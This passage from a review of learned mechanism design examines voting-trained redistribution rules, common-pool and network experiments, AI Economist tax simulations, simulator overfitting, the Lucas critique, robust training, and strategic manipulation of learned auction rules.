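| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 51.8% | 51.0% | 51.4% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 58.2% | 51.6% | 66.7% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 51.1% | 51.5% | 64.5% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 64.5% | 51.9% | 47.9% |

The clones predicted that the learned rule would narrowly beat the liberal egalitarian rule at every level of inequality. Among people, the learned rule won easily when everyone started equal but lost in the most unequal case, with 43.5% of 372 votes. Koster and colleagues combined the two most unequal cases, where the learned rule got 47.4% of the vote overall, and concluded that there was no reliable difference between the rules. Their test was one-tailed, so it could detect a win for the learned rule but not a loss. With 372 votes, 43.5% looks more like a defeat than a tie, although votes within a group are not independent.

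The clones were therefore good enough to train a popular rule, but they did not predict that it would be unpopular in the most unequal groups. Randomness in the voting formula may have pushed all their predictions towards 50%, but a designer who had only the clones' votes would still have missed the problem.

### Clones or payoff-maximisers?

Cloning requires thousands of recorded games, so Koster and colleagues tested whether a designer could do as well without it. They trained a second designer in the same way, but on simulated players who learned to maximise their own earnings. These players voted by the same formula as the clones. A new group of 736 people then compared the two designers' rules, and 57.2% preferred the rule from the designer trained on clones.

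With unequal endowments, the designer trained on payoff-maximisers learned to pay mainly the three poorer players, who hold three quarters of the votes. When real people played, the rich player soon stopped contributing. The fund shrank, so the poorer players lost out too. When everyone started with 10 coins, the two rules were about equally popular.

This is the best evidence that data on human behaviour can improve a learned rule, but it has two limits. First, most of the advantage came from groups with moderate inequality, where the clone-trained rule won about two thirds of the vote, compared with 51% and 55% in the two most unequal cases. Second, the payoff-maximisers began by contributing half their endowment on average and adjusted only a little after each round, so the designer may have learned to take advantage of rich players who were slow to stop contributing. A designer trained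 on players who responded faster might have found a less extreme rule.

Koster and colleagues also tested the learned rule against human referees. They trained 61 former players for up to an hour to divide the fund, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. The endowments were 10, 4, 4 and 4, one of the hardest cases for the learned rule, but it still won 62.4% of votes. The referees tied payouts less closely to contributions and gave too little to poorer players who contributed generously. They had practised on only a few games with clones, while the designer had trained on millions, but they could take a player's earlier behaviour into account, which the learned rule could not.

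### Starting from a random rule

*HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) kept its clones up to date by collecting new data each time the rule changed. It started from a random rule in the same kind of game. In each cycle, people played two games under the current rule and voted for the one they preferred. The games differed only in how people happened to behave, but the votes still showed which outcomes people liked. The designer then trained against copies of itself to win the votes of the updated clones.

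The method took seven cycles and 1,656 people, and cost about $40,000. Behaviour changed with the rule. On data from the fourth cycle, clones trained on the first two cycles had 23.3% more prediction error than clones trained on all four, and clones trained on three cycles had 13.8% more. Part of the gap may be due to the newest clones having more data and larger networks, but the gap is what one would expect if people adapt to each new rule.

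The final rule also withheld money from players who contributed little. When the poorer players had 8 coins each and contributed 2, a rich player who contributed nothing received 17% of the fund under the fourth version of the rule and 6.1% under the seventh.

In a new test with people, the final rule won 54.3% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, just short of conventional statistical significance (p < 0.06). This is close to the earlier result against the same rival, though the new rule was trained on about a quarter as many games. But the people in each training cycle have to play under an unfinished rule, which is random in the first cycle. Balaguer and colleagues accept that the method is suitable only where such experiments are safe, and suggest starting from a rule trained in simulation or ruling out harmful rules in advance.

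### Keeping a common pool from running out

In the voting games, the money available in one round did not depend on the previous round. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) studied a pool that people can use up. The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. Each round, the designer divides some or all of it among four players, who keep what they like and return the rest. The returned amount grows by 40% and goes back into the pool.

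If each player receives 50 units and returns 36, the 144 units they return grow to 201.6, so the pool is full again and each has kept 14. If each returns only 30, the pool falls to 168. Players can keep up to 29% of what they receive without shrinking the pool, but each earns more in the short run by keeping everything.

The training data came from 537 games, some played under hand-written rules and some under early versions of the learned rule. The designer then trained on the resulting clones to maximise *surplus*, the total amount players kept. In the first experiment, 160 groups of people played for 40 rounds without knowing when the game would end. The proportional rule gave each player a share based on what she had returned in the previous round, and the mixed rule set shares halfway between proportional and equal.

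| Rule | Games lasting 40 rounds with at least one active player | Games lasting 40 rounds with all four | Gini index of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Learned | 65% | about 36% | just over 0.2 |

The learned rule produced about 150% more surplus than the proportional rule, the best hand-written rule, and shared it more equally. The equal and mixed rules had lower Gini indices mostly because there was little to share. The proportional rule kept the pool going by excluding people. A player who returned nothing even once received nothing from then on, and often only one player was left.

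The learned rule excluded such players too, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It was stricter when the pool was low and shared more equally when the pool was nearly full. Its advantage over the mixed rule was smaller in keeping everyone involved, with all four players lasting to the end in only slightly more games.

For every rule, the surplus, inequality, number of active players and time until the pool ran out followed much the same pattern among clones as among people. This was partly because the researchers had selected clones that produced high surplus under the hand-written rules and low surplus under a random one. The clones also predicted that, if allowed to continue, games would last an average of 105 rounds under the proportional rule and 271 under the learned rule, but no group of people has played for nearly that long.

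### Replacing the network with a formula

A neural network is difficult to explain to the people it governs. After studying the learned rule, Koster and colleagues wrote a simple formula that behaves in a similar way. If the pool contains R units, player i receives

w · R/4 + (1 − w) · R · (i's share of what players returned last round), with w = (R/200)²².

When the pool is full, w is 1 and everyone receives an equal share. The large exponent makes w fall quickly as the pool shrinks. A player who returned nothing in the last round would receive 50 units from a full pool, 15.4 from a pool of 190, 4.4 from a pool of 180 and almost nothing from a pool of 150. The researchers tried many exponents on the clones, and 22 gave the highest surplus. A lower exponent brings excluded players back while the pool is still low, but the offers they receive are too small for them to take a useful part.

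In a second experiment, with 40 groups per rule, the formula and the network both produced more surplus than the proportional rule. Their surpluses did not differ significantly, but the formula shared the surplus more equally. The clones had predicted the formula's success without training on any games played under it. This is stronger evidence for the clones than the first experiment, because nobody could have selected them to match data not yet collected.

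The team then trained a larger set of clones on 990 games and used them to train a new network. With 80 groups per rule, the new network produced more surplus than the formula, but the formula again distributed it more equally.

People rated the formula as fairer and easier to understand than the new network, and were more willing to play under it again. But the researchers had explained how the formula worked, while they told players under the network only its goal, which was to make everyone as much money as possible. Each group played under only one rule, so nobody compared the two directly. People may have rated the formula higher because it is more equal, because they understood it, or because they received a better explanation. An experiment in which the researchers also explained the network's behavior, such as its short exclusions, would help separate these possibilities.

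Ratings of clarity can also be misleading. In the voting study, Koster and colleagues gave the designer no memory so they could display its rule as a simple chart. The players never saw the chart and had to learn the rule from experience. They still rated the rule more transparent and predictable than equal division, which is about the simplest rule possible, so they may have been rating how much they liked the designer's rule.

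If the formula does as well as the network, researchers could use the network to discover what a good rule looks like, then adopt the formula, which people can read. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) looks for explainable rules for simulated networks in which each participant also has a local pool.

### Choosing people's neighbours

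*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) trains a designer that has no control over money. In each of 15 rounds, 16 players in a network choose whether to cooperate. Cooperating costs a player 0.05 for each neighbour and gives each neighbour 0.1. The designer then recommends links to make or break, and the players decide whether to follow its advice.

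The designer trained on simulated players, and McKee and colleagues then tested it on people. Cooperation began at about 70% on average. By the last round it was

- 42.8% when the network never changed,
- 57.0% with random recommendations,
- 61.2% with a hand-written method that separated cooperators from defectors, and
- 77.7% with the learned designer.

The learned designer moved defectors into small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators, rather than isolating them, and put cooperators at the centre of the network. Defectors still earned at least as much as cooperators on average, so the recommendations did not work by making defection unprofitable. They probably relied on people's tendency to return cooperation, and a designer trained on agents that only maximise their own payoffs might never have found them. Cooperation might not survive if people had more time to notice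 how well defectors were doing. The result comes from only 13 groups, though the difference from each alternative was large and statistically significant.

### What a majority vote leaves out

Researchers who train a designer on votes don't have to choose a welfare function, but a vote doesn't show how much someone gains or loses. Suppose a rule takes 6 coins from the rich player, gives 1 to each of the three others and wastes the other 3. If everyone votes in their own interest, the rule wins 75% of the vote even though the group is worse off. People in the voting study did largely vote in their own interest. By a wide margin, the best predictor of a player's vote was which rule she thought would benefit her.

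The rule trained on payoff-maximisers came close to this example. It failed because the rich player could withhold the contributions everyone else depended on. A minority with nothing to withhold would not have that protection. In these games the outnumbered player was also the richest, so favouring the majority usually reduced inequality, but in other settings the minority could be the poorest. Koster and colleagues suggest adding protections for minorities to the designer's objective, similar to those in constitutions. Someone would then have to decide which minorities to protect and how strongly, and voting was supposed to avoid part of that choice.

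Tacchetti and colleagues add that voting is only part of democracy. The players could not discuss the rules, propose changes or choose representatives. They also did not know that an algorithm had designed one of the rules, and some might have voted differently if they had.

### Short games between strangers

These experiments tested learned rules on new people, but mostly in the game the designer had trained on. The players in the voting and common-pool studies came from the UK and the US, through the same kinds of website as the people the clones had imitated. They played for small sums in sessions of about half an hour and could not talk to each other. The researchers also generally excluded games that someone left early, which affected about 10% of games in the common-pool study. If players were more likely to leave when a rule treated them badly, the remaining games would make that rule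 look better than it was.

Koster and colleagues gave people more time by having 80 groups play three common-pool games in a row, half under the new network and half under the proportional rule. They told the proportional groups that keeping 29% of each offer would sustain the pool. Surplus rose from the first game to the third under the network and fell under the proportional rule, so the network's advantage was not just due to players' inexperience. But people live under a tax or a fishing quota for years, much longer than three games of about 27 rounds each.

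Over such periods, people can form groups, agree on a common strategy or campaign to change the rule. A clone trained on data from isolated strangers has no examples of this. Tacchetti and colleagues note that imitation also misses cases where people suddenly change their behaviour because enough others have, as when telephones became worth buying once many people owned one.

In the five-minute tax games, some human players blocked others' access to wood and stone or trapped them in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do. Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of trade, since a player who cannot buy materials has less reason to let others gather them.

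## When does a learned rule fit its simulator and not the problem?

Simulator overfitting occurs when a learned rule scores well in training because of some feature of the simulation that the real setting lacks. A designer can overfit the values it sampled, the behaviour of its simulated participants, the layout and settings of the simulated world, or the formula it maximises. Testing the rule on newly sampled values can reveal only the first kind of overfitting, because the test still uses the same participants, world and formula.

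### Too few sampled values

Suppose a seller has to set one price for an item and knows what four past buyers were willing to pay: 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. A price of 0.8 would have sold to two of the four and earned an average of 0.4 per buyer, more than any other price. But if buyers' values are uniform between 0 and 1, only a fifth of future buyers will pay 0.8, and that price will earn an average of 0.16 per buyer, compared with 0.25 for a price of 0.5.

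More records reduce this error, and a *generalisation bound* shows how many are enough. If the seller chooses among 100 prices and has N records, then with 95% probability the average revenue on the records is within √(ln(4,000)/(2N)) of the true average for every price. This margin is 0.20 with 100 records and 0.02 with 10,000. With a million prices instead of 100, the margin for 10,000 records would rise only to 0.03.

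Most auction rules have continuous parameters, so the number of possible rules is infinite. *Generalization Guarantees for Multi-item Profit Maximization* (Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik, 2017) bounds the number of samples needed in this case. For any one buyer, revenue rises linearly with the price until the price passes her value, and then drops to zero. Similarly, in many auctions and menus, profit for any fixed set of values is linear in the rule's d parameters except where they cross one of t flat boundaries. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy then grows roughly in proportion to d log(dt). Doubling the number of parameters takes slightly more than twice as many samples, and halving the error takes four times as many. Their earlier paper, *Sample Complexity of Automated Mechanism Design* (2016), shows that for the most flexible auctions of bundles, the number of samples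 needed can grow exponentially with the number of items.

These bounds cover the worst case and are very loose for large rules. A RochetNet menu with 1,000 options for two items has 3,000 parameters and about 500,000 boundaries, one for each pair of options. With 640,000 samples, the formula allows an error of about 0.6 even without its constants. That is more than the menu's revenue of 0.55, although RochetNet did almost perfectly in tests. Researchers therefore usually rely on tests with new values.

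Overfitting to a sample of bidders' values is the easiest kind to avoid in a simulator, which can generate new values with almost no effort. It matters more when a seller has only a limited record of real bids. Generalization bounds also assume that future bidders resemble past ones and that everyone bids honestly, so they don't protect against lies that a search for regret has missed.

### Workers who value money differently

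In *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when a designer is wrong about participants' preferences. Their method was first known as ERMAS. They used the AI Economist's simulated world, where a number η sets how quickly extra coins lose value to a worker. The standard designer trains on workers with η = 0.23. A worker with 100 coins values one more coin about 17% less at η = 0.27 than at η = 0.23.

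The table gives equality times productivity for different taxes and workers. The test workers also learned by reinforcement learning.

| Tax | η = 0.11 | η = 0.19 | η = 0.23 | η = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | 527 | 427 | 326 | 162 |
| US federal tax | 637 | 497 | 335 | 150 |
| Saez formula | 597 | 487 | 381 | 189 |
| Designer trained at 0.11 | 683 | 506 | 253 | 140 |
| Designer trained at 0.19 | 665 | 543 | 308 | 82 |
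| Designer trained at 0.23 | 628 | 515 | 386 | 123 |
| Designer trained at 0.27 | 603 | 477 | 339 | 137 |
| Worst-case training | 646 | 514 | 375 | 164 |

The designer trained at η = 0.19 had the highest score when tested with the kind of worker it was trained on. When η rose by just 0.04, its taxes did worse than no taxes. The designer trained at η = 0.11 did worse still.

The results at 0.27 are harder to interpret. The standard designer scored 123, far below the Saez formula, but a designer trained on the same workers it was tested on reached only 137. Most of the shortfall therefore seems to come from the difficulty of learning a good tax for these workers, not from the mismatch between training and test.

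### One economy, several outcomes

A designer can also know participants' preferences and still be wrong about their behaviour, because the same preferences may lead to more than one stable outcome. Curry, Trott and colleagues (2022) simulated an economy of consumers, firms and a government, and found several distinct outcomes when firms could also export (*Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents using Deep Reinforcement Learning*). They note that the outcome may depend on how the economy works and where it starts, but also on the learning algorithm and the type of neural network, which the researchers choose and which have no counterpart in a real economy.

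The order of training might matter too. Consumers learned first, while prices and wages did not respond to them. When the firms began to learn, they quickly raised prices and cut wages, which hurt the consumers. Three runs had similar outcomes, but all three used the same order.

Curry and colleagues checked whether an outcome was close to an equilibrium by retraining one type of agent at a time and seeing whether it improved. This method can miss a better response, and they give no upper limit on how much better that response could be. A tax that suits one such outcome could do badly in another that the designer never encountered.

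### A different tax for every map

The AI Economist's schedules depended heavily on the setting. Zheng and colleagues compared runs across 12 settings, which combined six arrangements of maps and workers with two objectives. The median distance was 0.15 between schedules from the same setting and 0.57 between schedules from different settings. If these are Euclidean distances between sets of seven rates, and the gap is spread evenly across the brackets, they correspond to differences of about 6 and 22 percentage points per bracket.

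Zheng and colleagues read the differences as evidence that their method adapts to each scenario. They point out that the best tax should change when, for example, different workers can reach the richer half of the map. But each designer may instead have learned the quirks of one map. Workers' building skills were the same in every run and determined where each worker started. A designer could therefore do well with a tax schedule that suits one particular arrangement of ten workers.

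The distances aren't enough to decide between these readings, because very different schedules may produce almost the same welfare, as in the one-worker example, where taxes of 0.45 and 0.55 both raise 24.75. Some of the difference also comes from the two objectives.

A better test would run each trained designer on the other maps, with workers who have had time to learn its taxes, and compare it with a designer trained on that map and with the Saez formula. If its taxes did nearly as well as those of the designer trained on that map, the differences between their schedules would hardly matter. If they did worse than the formula, the designer would need an accurate map of any economy before it could help. Training one designer on many random maps and testing it on new ones would show whether it can adapt without retraining. Zheng and colleagues report neither test. Their results for different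 values of η suggest that both readings could be partly right. Three of the four designers each outscored all the others on their own kind of worker, and some did very badly on other kinds.

### A pandemic policy fitted to 2020

Real data can make a simulator more accurate, but a designer can still overfit the parameters estimated from the data. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) applied the AI Economist's method to COVID-19 in the United States. In its simulation, 51 governors, for the 50 states and Washington, D.C., each chose one of ten levels of restrictions and could change it at most once every 28 days. The designer was the federal government, which set a payment of up to $55 per person per day. Payments reduce the economic harm from restrictions, so they can lead governors to impose stricter ones.

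The researchers used data from 2020 to estimate how restrictions affected infections and unemployment. When they ran the model with the actual policies, it accounted for 80% of the variation in unemployment and 39% of the variation in deaths that year. For the first four months of 2021, which they had not used for fitting, it accounted for 54% and 35%.

The learned policies imposed stricter rules at the start and relaxed them sooner than the actual policies did. In the simulation, they led to considerably fewer deaths and somewhat higher average unemployment. The federal welfare score rose by 4.7%, and scores rose in 33 of the 51 jurisdictions.

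Trott and colleagues then tested the policies in altered versions of the simulator. They weakened or strengthened the effect of restrictions on infections by up to 15%, and the effect on unemployment by up to 50%. The learned policies kept their advantage across most of this range and lost it only when the changes were large.

This is useful evidence that modest errors in two estimates would not reverse the result, but the comparison gives the learned policies an advantage. They could react to infections and unemployment in each altered simulation, while the actual policies were a fixed record of what governors had done, even though real governors would have reacted too.

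The altered worlds also had the same structure as the original. In all of them, the virus had one variant, nobody caught it twice, infections did not cross state lines, and people never tired of restrictions. The learned policies tended to relax restrictions as time passed, whatever the state of the pandemic, possibly in part because vaccines arrived on the same date in every run. Trott and colleagues suggest that a practitioner could reduce or remove the policy's reliance on elapsed time.

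### Weights that nobody chose

A designer also exploits errors in the objective's formula. In the pandemic model, each government maximised αH + (1 − α)E, where H is a health score, E is an economic score and α is the weight on health. Nobody knows what weights real governments used, so Trott and colleagues inferred them by assuming that the actual policies had struck the best available balance along a curve whose shape they also assumed. The assumption that those policies were the best available is hard to reconcile with their finding that better ones existed.

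The size of the payments depended heavily on the choice of weight. With the inferred weights, the learned federal policy paid out $35 billion on average, compared with $630 billion in reality. Quadrupling the federal government's weight on health relative to the economy raised payments to $4.4 trillion.

An objective can also be wrong in a way that no choice of weight would fix. The formula in *LLM Economist*, for example, can rise when a worker becomes worse off. More varied maps and participants would not help, because the formula would stay the same. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) treats a wrong objective as a separate gap between simulation and reality, alongside errors in what agents observe, what their actions do and how the world changes. Among other remedies, it lists correcting the simulated reward with a limited amount of real data. For a tax, someone would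 first have to decide what counts as a good outcome in those data.

### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas's argument against using past behaviour to evaluate new policies has four steps:

1. People choose what serves them best under the current policy.
2. When the policy changes, what serves them best changes too.
3. A model fitted to past behaviour therefore describes how people act under the old policy.
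4. Such a model can't reliably predict the effects of a new policy.

Suppose an economist has only seen the worker from the earlier example at a tax of 0.2, when she supplies 8 units of labour. The economist assumes she will still supply 8 units at a tax of 0.5, and so predicts that this tax will raise 40. It raises 25, because she cuts her labour to 5 units.

Zheng and colleagues say that the AI Economist escapes this critique because its workers relearn their behaviour under each tax. Evans, Ganesh and colleagues (2025), whose *ADAGE* is a general framework for such simulations, say only that this adaptation "helps mitigate" the critique.

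The more cautious wording is right, because participants can only relearn with the preferences and actions that researchers gave them. Suppose again that the only evidence is 8 units of labour at a tax of 0.2. This fits a worker who supplies 10(1 − t) units at tax t, for whom the best tax is 0.5, and equally well one who supplies 15.6(1 − t)³ units, for whom the best tax is 0.25. If the real worker is the second, a designer that trains on the first will still learn a tax of 0.5, which raises 9.8 when 0.25 would have raised 16.5. This happens even if the simulated worker adapts perfectly, because it was given the wrong preferences.

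Leaving an action out of the simulator can be worse. If the real worker can take an equally good job in the next town, where the tax is 0.3, any higher tax raises nothing because she will move. No amount of training will reveal this if the simulated worker lacks that option.

Tacchetti and colleagues accept that simulations can give economists evidence they lack about policies nobody has tried. They add that the value of this evidence depends on how plausible the model is and how well it fits the data. Even a good fit may not be enough, as the example of the two workers shows. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a difference in research culture on this point. Econometricians ask whether the data can rule out other models that fit equally well, while reinforcement learning researchers usually take their simulator as given.

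The pandemic model only partly addresses Lucas's argument. Its governors relearn their decisions under every federal policy, but the public does not adapt. Two fixed equations, estimated under the policies of 2020, determine how restrictions affect infections and jobs, so Lucas's original argument applies to them in full.

Researchers can also use two-level learning to fit a simulator to data. In ADAGE, the designer can adjust hidden parameters until the simulated outcomes match real ones, while the participants keep adapting. This is better than guessing the parameters, though several sets of values may match the same data. Evans and colleagues also used ADAGE to set taxes in TaxAI. Households had higher welfare and more equal wealth than in an economy without taxes, which was the only comparison made.

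### What the remedies cost

If researchers can't tell which model is right, they can train the designer on several. *Domain randomisation* draws new simulator settings for each training run, and the designer maximises its average score. *Worst-case training* maximises the lowest score across a chosen range of settings. The table shows both methods applied to the two workers above.

| Training | Tax | Revenue from the first worker | Revenue from the second worker |
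|---|---|---|---|
| On the first worker only | 0.50 | 25.0 | 9.8 |
| On both, equally often | 0.36 | 23.0 | 14.7 |
| For the worst case | 0.25 | 18.8 | 16.5 |

Randomisation loses 8% of the revenue from the first worker but raises 50% more from the second. Worst-case training loses a quarter of the revenue from the first. Neither method helps if the real worker is unlike both workers, for example because she can move to the next town.

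Zhao and colleagues used a form of worst-case training that needs no list of alternative workers. The simulated workers try to raise their own payoff and lower the designer's score, but the training program limits how much of their own payoff they give up. The designer therefore trains against a range of behaviour that harms it but is still fairly sensible. They prove that a suitable limit covers workers whose preferences differ slightly from the assumed ones and workers who make small mistakes.

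In the earlier table, this training lowered the score with the expected workers by about 3% and raised the score at η = 0.27 from 123 to 164. The Saez formula scored 189 at 0.27, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the method matches or beats the AI Economist and the standard taxes throughout. The 15% improvement in the paper's abstract matches the method's gain over no taxes, but the Saez formula gained 17% on the same measure. The method makes a learned tax less fragile, but the older Saez formula was already fairly robust.

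Agrawal, Dyer and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in a larger simulation. In *Robust Policy Design in Agent-Based Simulators using Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, they trained policies in a simulated economy with households, firms, a central bank and a government. Small changes to the model noticeably reduced the policies' effectiveness. Training against deliberately harmful changes made the policies more robust, even to kinds of change not used in training, though these were also simulated.

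Worst-case training can also overfit, because a designer can learn to withstand one particular opponent. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary* reports that existing methods often do this when the opponent distorts what agents observe. Training against several different opponents can help but takes more computation. Somebody also has to choose the range of possible worlds. A range that is too narrow may leave out the real world, while one that is too wide makes the designer needlessly cautious. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* identifies this choice as an open problem, along with the amount of data required, which can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

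An easier precaution is to use some participants only for testing. Preferably, they should learn by a different algorithm, since a rule may depend on how its participants learn as well as on their goals. Zhao and colleagues partly did this by testing taxes on workers whose training had rewarded random behaviour 10 or 100 times as strongly. The standard designer did about as well as the Saez formula with both groups. But all these workers used the same learning algorithm, as did the newly trained agents in the Coin Game experiment on payments.

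Each extra algorithm needs its own tuning and training, and researchers who keep adjusting a rule until it passes will eventually overfit it to the test participants too. If the researchers assumed the wrong preferences or actions, simulated test participants will also share that mistake. Tests on people avoid this problem. In the voting experiments, such tests showed that a designer trained on behavioural clones produced a more popular rule than one trained on payoff-maximisers.

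## How can participants exploit a learned rule, and the designer exploit participants?

Designers often keep learning after a rule takes effect, for example by resetting an auction's reserve price from recent bids. Participants who know this have a new reason to act strategically, because their behaviour affects later rules. Bidders who lied to RegretNet and its successors gained within a single auction. When the designer keeps learning, a participant may accept a loss now to get a better rule later. The AI Economist's workers also planned ahead when they shifted income between years, but they were responding to the tax schedule, not trying to change it.

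### A buyer who halves her bids

Suppose a seller offers one item a day to the same buyer, whose value for it changes daily and is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each day the buyer submits a bid, and she buys the item if her bid is at least the seller's price. The seller sets the price that would have earned the most from her past bids.

If she bids honestly, a price of r earns r(1 − r) on average, so the seller learns to charge 0.5. Her surplus averages 0.125 a day and revenue averages 0.25. If she always bids half her value, her bids lie between 0 and 0.5, so a price of r appears to earn r(1 − 2r) and the seller learns to charge 0.25. She still buys only when her value is above 0.5, but pays half as much, so her surplus doubles to 0.25 and revenue falls to 0.125.

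While the price is still 0.5, her halved bids are too low to win, so the lie costs her 0.125 a day. Once the price falls, she gains an extra 0.125 a day. If she cares equally about every day, the lie is profitable once the low price has lasted longer than the learning period.

She could do even better by bidding 0.01 every day. With no rival bidders, the seller has only her bids to learn from, so the price would fall to 0.01 and she would keep almost all of the item's average value of 0.5.

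Theories of learned auctions usually avoid this problem by assuming that everyone bids honestly while the seller collects data, as the generalisation bounds described earlier do. *Adversarial learning for revenue-maximizing auctions* (2019) calls this an artificial asymmetry between bidders and seller. Nedelec, Calauzènes and Perchet (2020), in *Learning in repeated auctions*, survey ways bidders can exploit it, including by lowering their own reserve prices.

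### Learning prices from a patient buyer

Many auctions on online advertising exchanges have only one bidder, so the reserve price determines all the revenue. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies a seller who posts a price each round and sees only whether the buyer accepts it.

An ordinary no-regret algorithm is little help to this seller. If the buyer refuses every price above 0.01, the best fixed price in hindsight is 0.01, so the seller has no regret but earns almost nothing. A better learning algorithm reaches that result sooner.

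Amin and colleagues therefore defined *strategic regret*, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer. Over T rounds it is

T · p* · P(v ≥ p*) − actual revenue,

where v is the buyer's value and p* is the best price for an honest buyer. The actual revenue comes from a buyer who knows the seller's algorithm and responds to it as profitably as possible.

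The seller's loss depends on the buyer's patience. If she values surplus in the next round at γ times surplus now, her horizon is H = 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is about 10 rounds for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Amin and colleagues proved that for any seller algorithm, some buyer causes a strategic regret of at least H/12. If the buyer doesn't discount the future, H equals T, so the loss never becomes a negligible share of revenue.

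A simple algorithm works against an impatient buyer whose value never changes. The seller starts at a price of 1, lowers it slightly after each refusal and never raises it. If the buyer's value is 0.5 and there are a million rounds, a seller who knew that value could earn 500,000. The algorithm is guaranteed to lose at most about 4% of that if the buyer's horizon is 10 rounds, but the limit rises to 40% if the horizon is 100 rounds.

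Amin and colleagues argue that advertisers are impatient, because an advertisement for a product someone has just viewed soon loses its value. However, the horizon is measured in auctions, not days. If an advertisement loses half its value each day and the advertiser takes part in 1,000 auctions a day, the horizon is about 1,400 auctions. The guarantee then doesn't rule out the seller losing everything, although the actual loss could be much smaller.

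### Bidders trained against the seller

Rival bidders make manipulation less profitable, because a bidder who bids too low loses items to them. Nedelec, El Karoui and Perchet (2019), in *Learning to bid in revenue-maximizing auctions*, trained a neural network to find the most profitable dishonest bids when there are rivals. The network takes a bidder's value as input and outputs a bid. It is trained to maximise her long-run surplus when her rivals bid honestly and the seller sets the auction's rules from the distribution of her bids.

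The table gives the bidder's average surplus per auction when all values are uniform between 0 and 1.

| Auction and bidding | 2 bidders | 3 bidders | 4 bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price with the best reserve, honest | 0.083 | 0.057 | 0.040 |
| Second-price without a reserve, honest | 0.166 | 0.083 | 0.050 |
| Second-price with learned personal reserves, trained | 0.141 | 0.077 | 0.048 |
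| Myerson's auction learned from bids, trained | 0.246 | 0.131 | 0.079 |

Training raised the bidder's surplus by about 70% in the two-bidder auction with personal reserves and almost tripled it in Myerson's auction. Myerson's auction is the most profitable for a seller who knows how each bidder's values are distributed. But the seller uses those distributions both to choose the winner and to set reserve prices, so a bidder who distorts them has more to gain.

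With two bidders, a bidder's best strategy against Myerson's auction is to bid almost nothing. The seller concludes that her values are tiny and gives her a virtual value just above zero. Her rival has a negative virtual value whenever his value is below 0.5, so she wins half the time and pays almost nothing. Her surplus is then close to 0.25, half her average value of 0.5. The seller earns only what the rival pays, about 0.25, instead of the 0.417 it would earn from two honest bidders.

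Manipulation does not always hurt the seller, though. In the one-buyer example, suppose the buyer bids honestly when her value v is at least 0.5, and otherwise bids the higher of 0.25/(1 − v) and 0.251. At a value of 0.1, for example, she bids about 0.278. A price of 0.251 now earns the seller 0.251 because she always buys, while any higher price up to 0.5 earns 0.25. The seller therefore lowers the price to 0.251, and the buyer's surplus rises from 0.125 to 0.249. She sometimes buys at a loss, but she also buys at a profit on many days when the honest price would have been too high. A seller who tracked only revenue would not detect the manipulation.

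Nedelec and colleagues proved that such strategies are at least locally optimal among those in which the bidder bids truthfully when her value is high. These strategies can be fragile, because the seller may be almost indifferent between very different prices. In one of their examples, a tiny change in bidding could raise the value at which the bidder starts to win from 0.18 to 0.58 and cut her surplus from 0.14 to 0.09.

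Their experiments also favour the bidder, since the seller reacts immediately to her bids and nobody else bids strategically. *Robust Stackelberg buyers in repeated auctions* (2019) considers several strategic buyers facing a seller that first explores and then exploits what it has learned. It offers simple strategies that buyers can adapt to how much they know about the game.

### Bidders who settle on low bids

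Learning bidders can also reduce revenue without anyone planning it. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated two bidders that both valued every item at 1 and could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Each used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run payoff of each possible bid, usually chooses the bid with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another. The bidders had no record of earlier auctions, so they could not deliberately punish a rival for bidding high.

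In a single auction, the only equilibrium is for both bidders to bid 0.95, whether the winner pays the higher bid (first-price) or the lower bid (second-price). After up to a million auctions, average revenue was 0.95 in second-price auctions but only 0.24 in first-price auctions. The first-price result hardly changed when the bidders never stopped exploring and the simulation ran for 100 million auctions.

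To see why, suppose both bid 0.30 in first-price auctions. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average.

1. One bidder tries 0.35, wins every time and earns 0.65.
2. The other now earns nothing, starts trying other bids and eventually also settles on 0.35.
3. Each now earns only 0.325, while both still have a higher estimate for 0.30 from before.
4. Both go back to 0.30.

In a second-price auction, a bidder who raises her bid above her rival's 0.30 pays 0.30 whether she bids 0.35 or 0.95. She therefore has no incentive to stay close to her rival's bid or to lower her own again.

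Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several other explanations, including that second-price auctions are easier to learn because honest bidding is always a best response. But auctions that charged a weighted average of the two bids became gradually more competitive as the weight on the lower bid increased, even though honest bidding was not always a best response in any of them. Starting both bidders at 0.40 did not produce lasting collusion in second-price auctions, but bids did fall when the researchers made the algorithms favour low bids while exploring, which supports their explanation.

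The seller can break the cycle by telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won. A bidder who learns that her rival bid 0.35 can calculate that a bid of 0.30 would have earned nothing, and lower her estimate of what that bid earns. When bidders had this information, bids in first-price auctions rose close to 0.95. Google began giving it to buyers in 2019, when it changed its display-advertising auctions to first-price.

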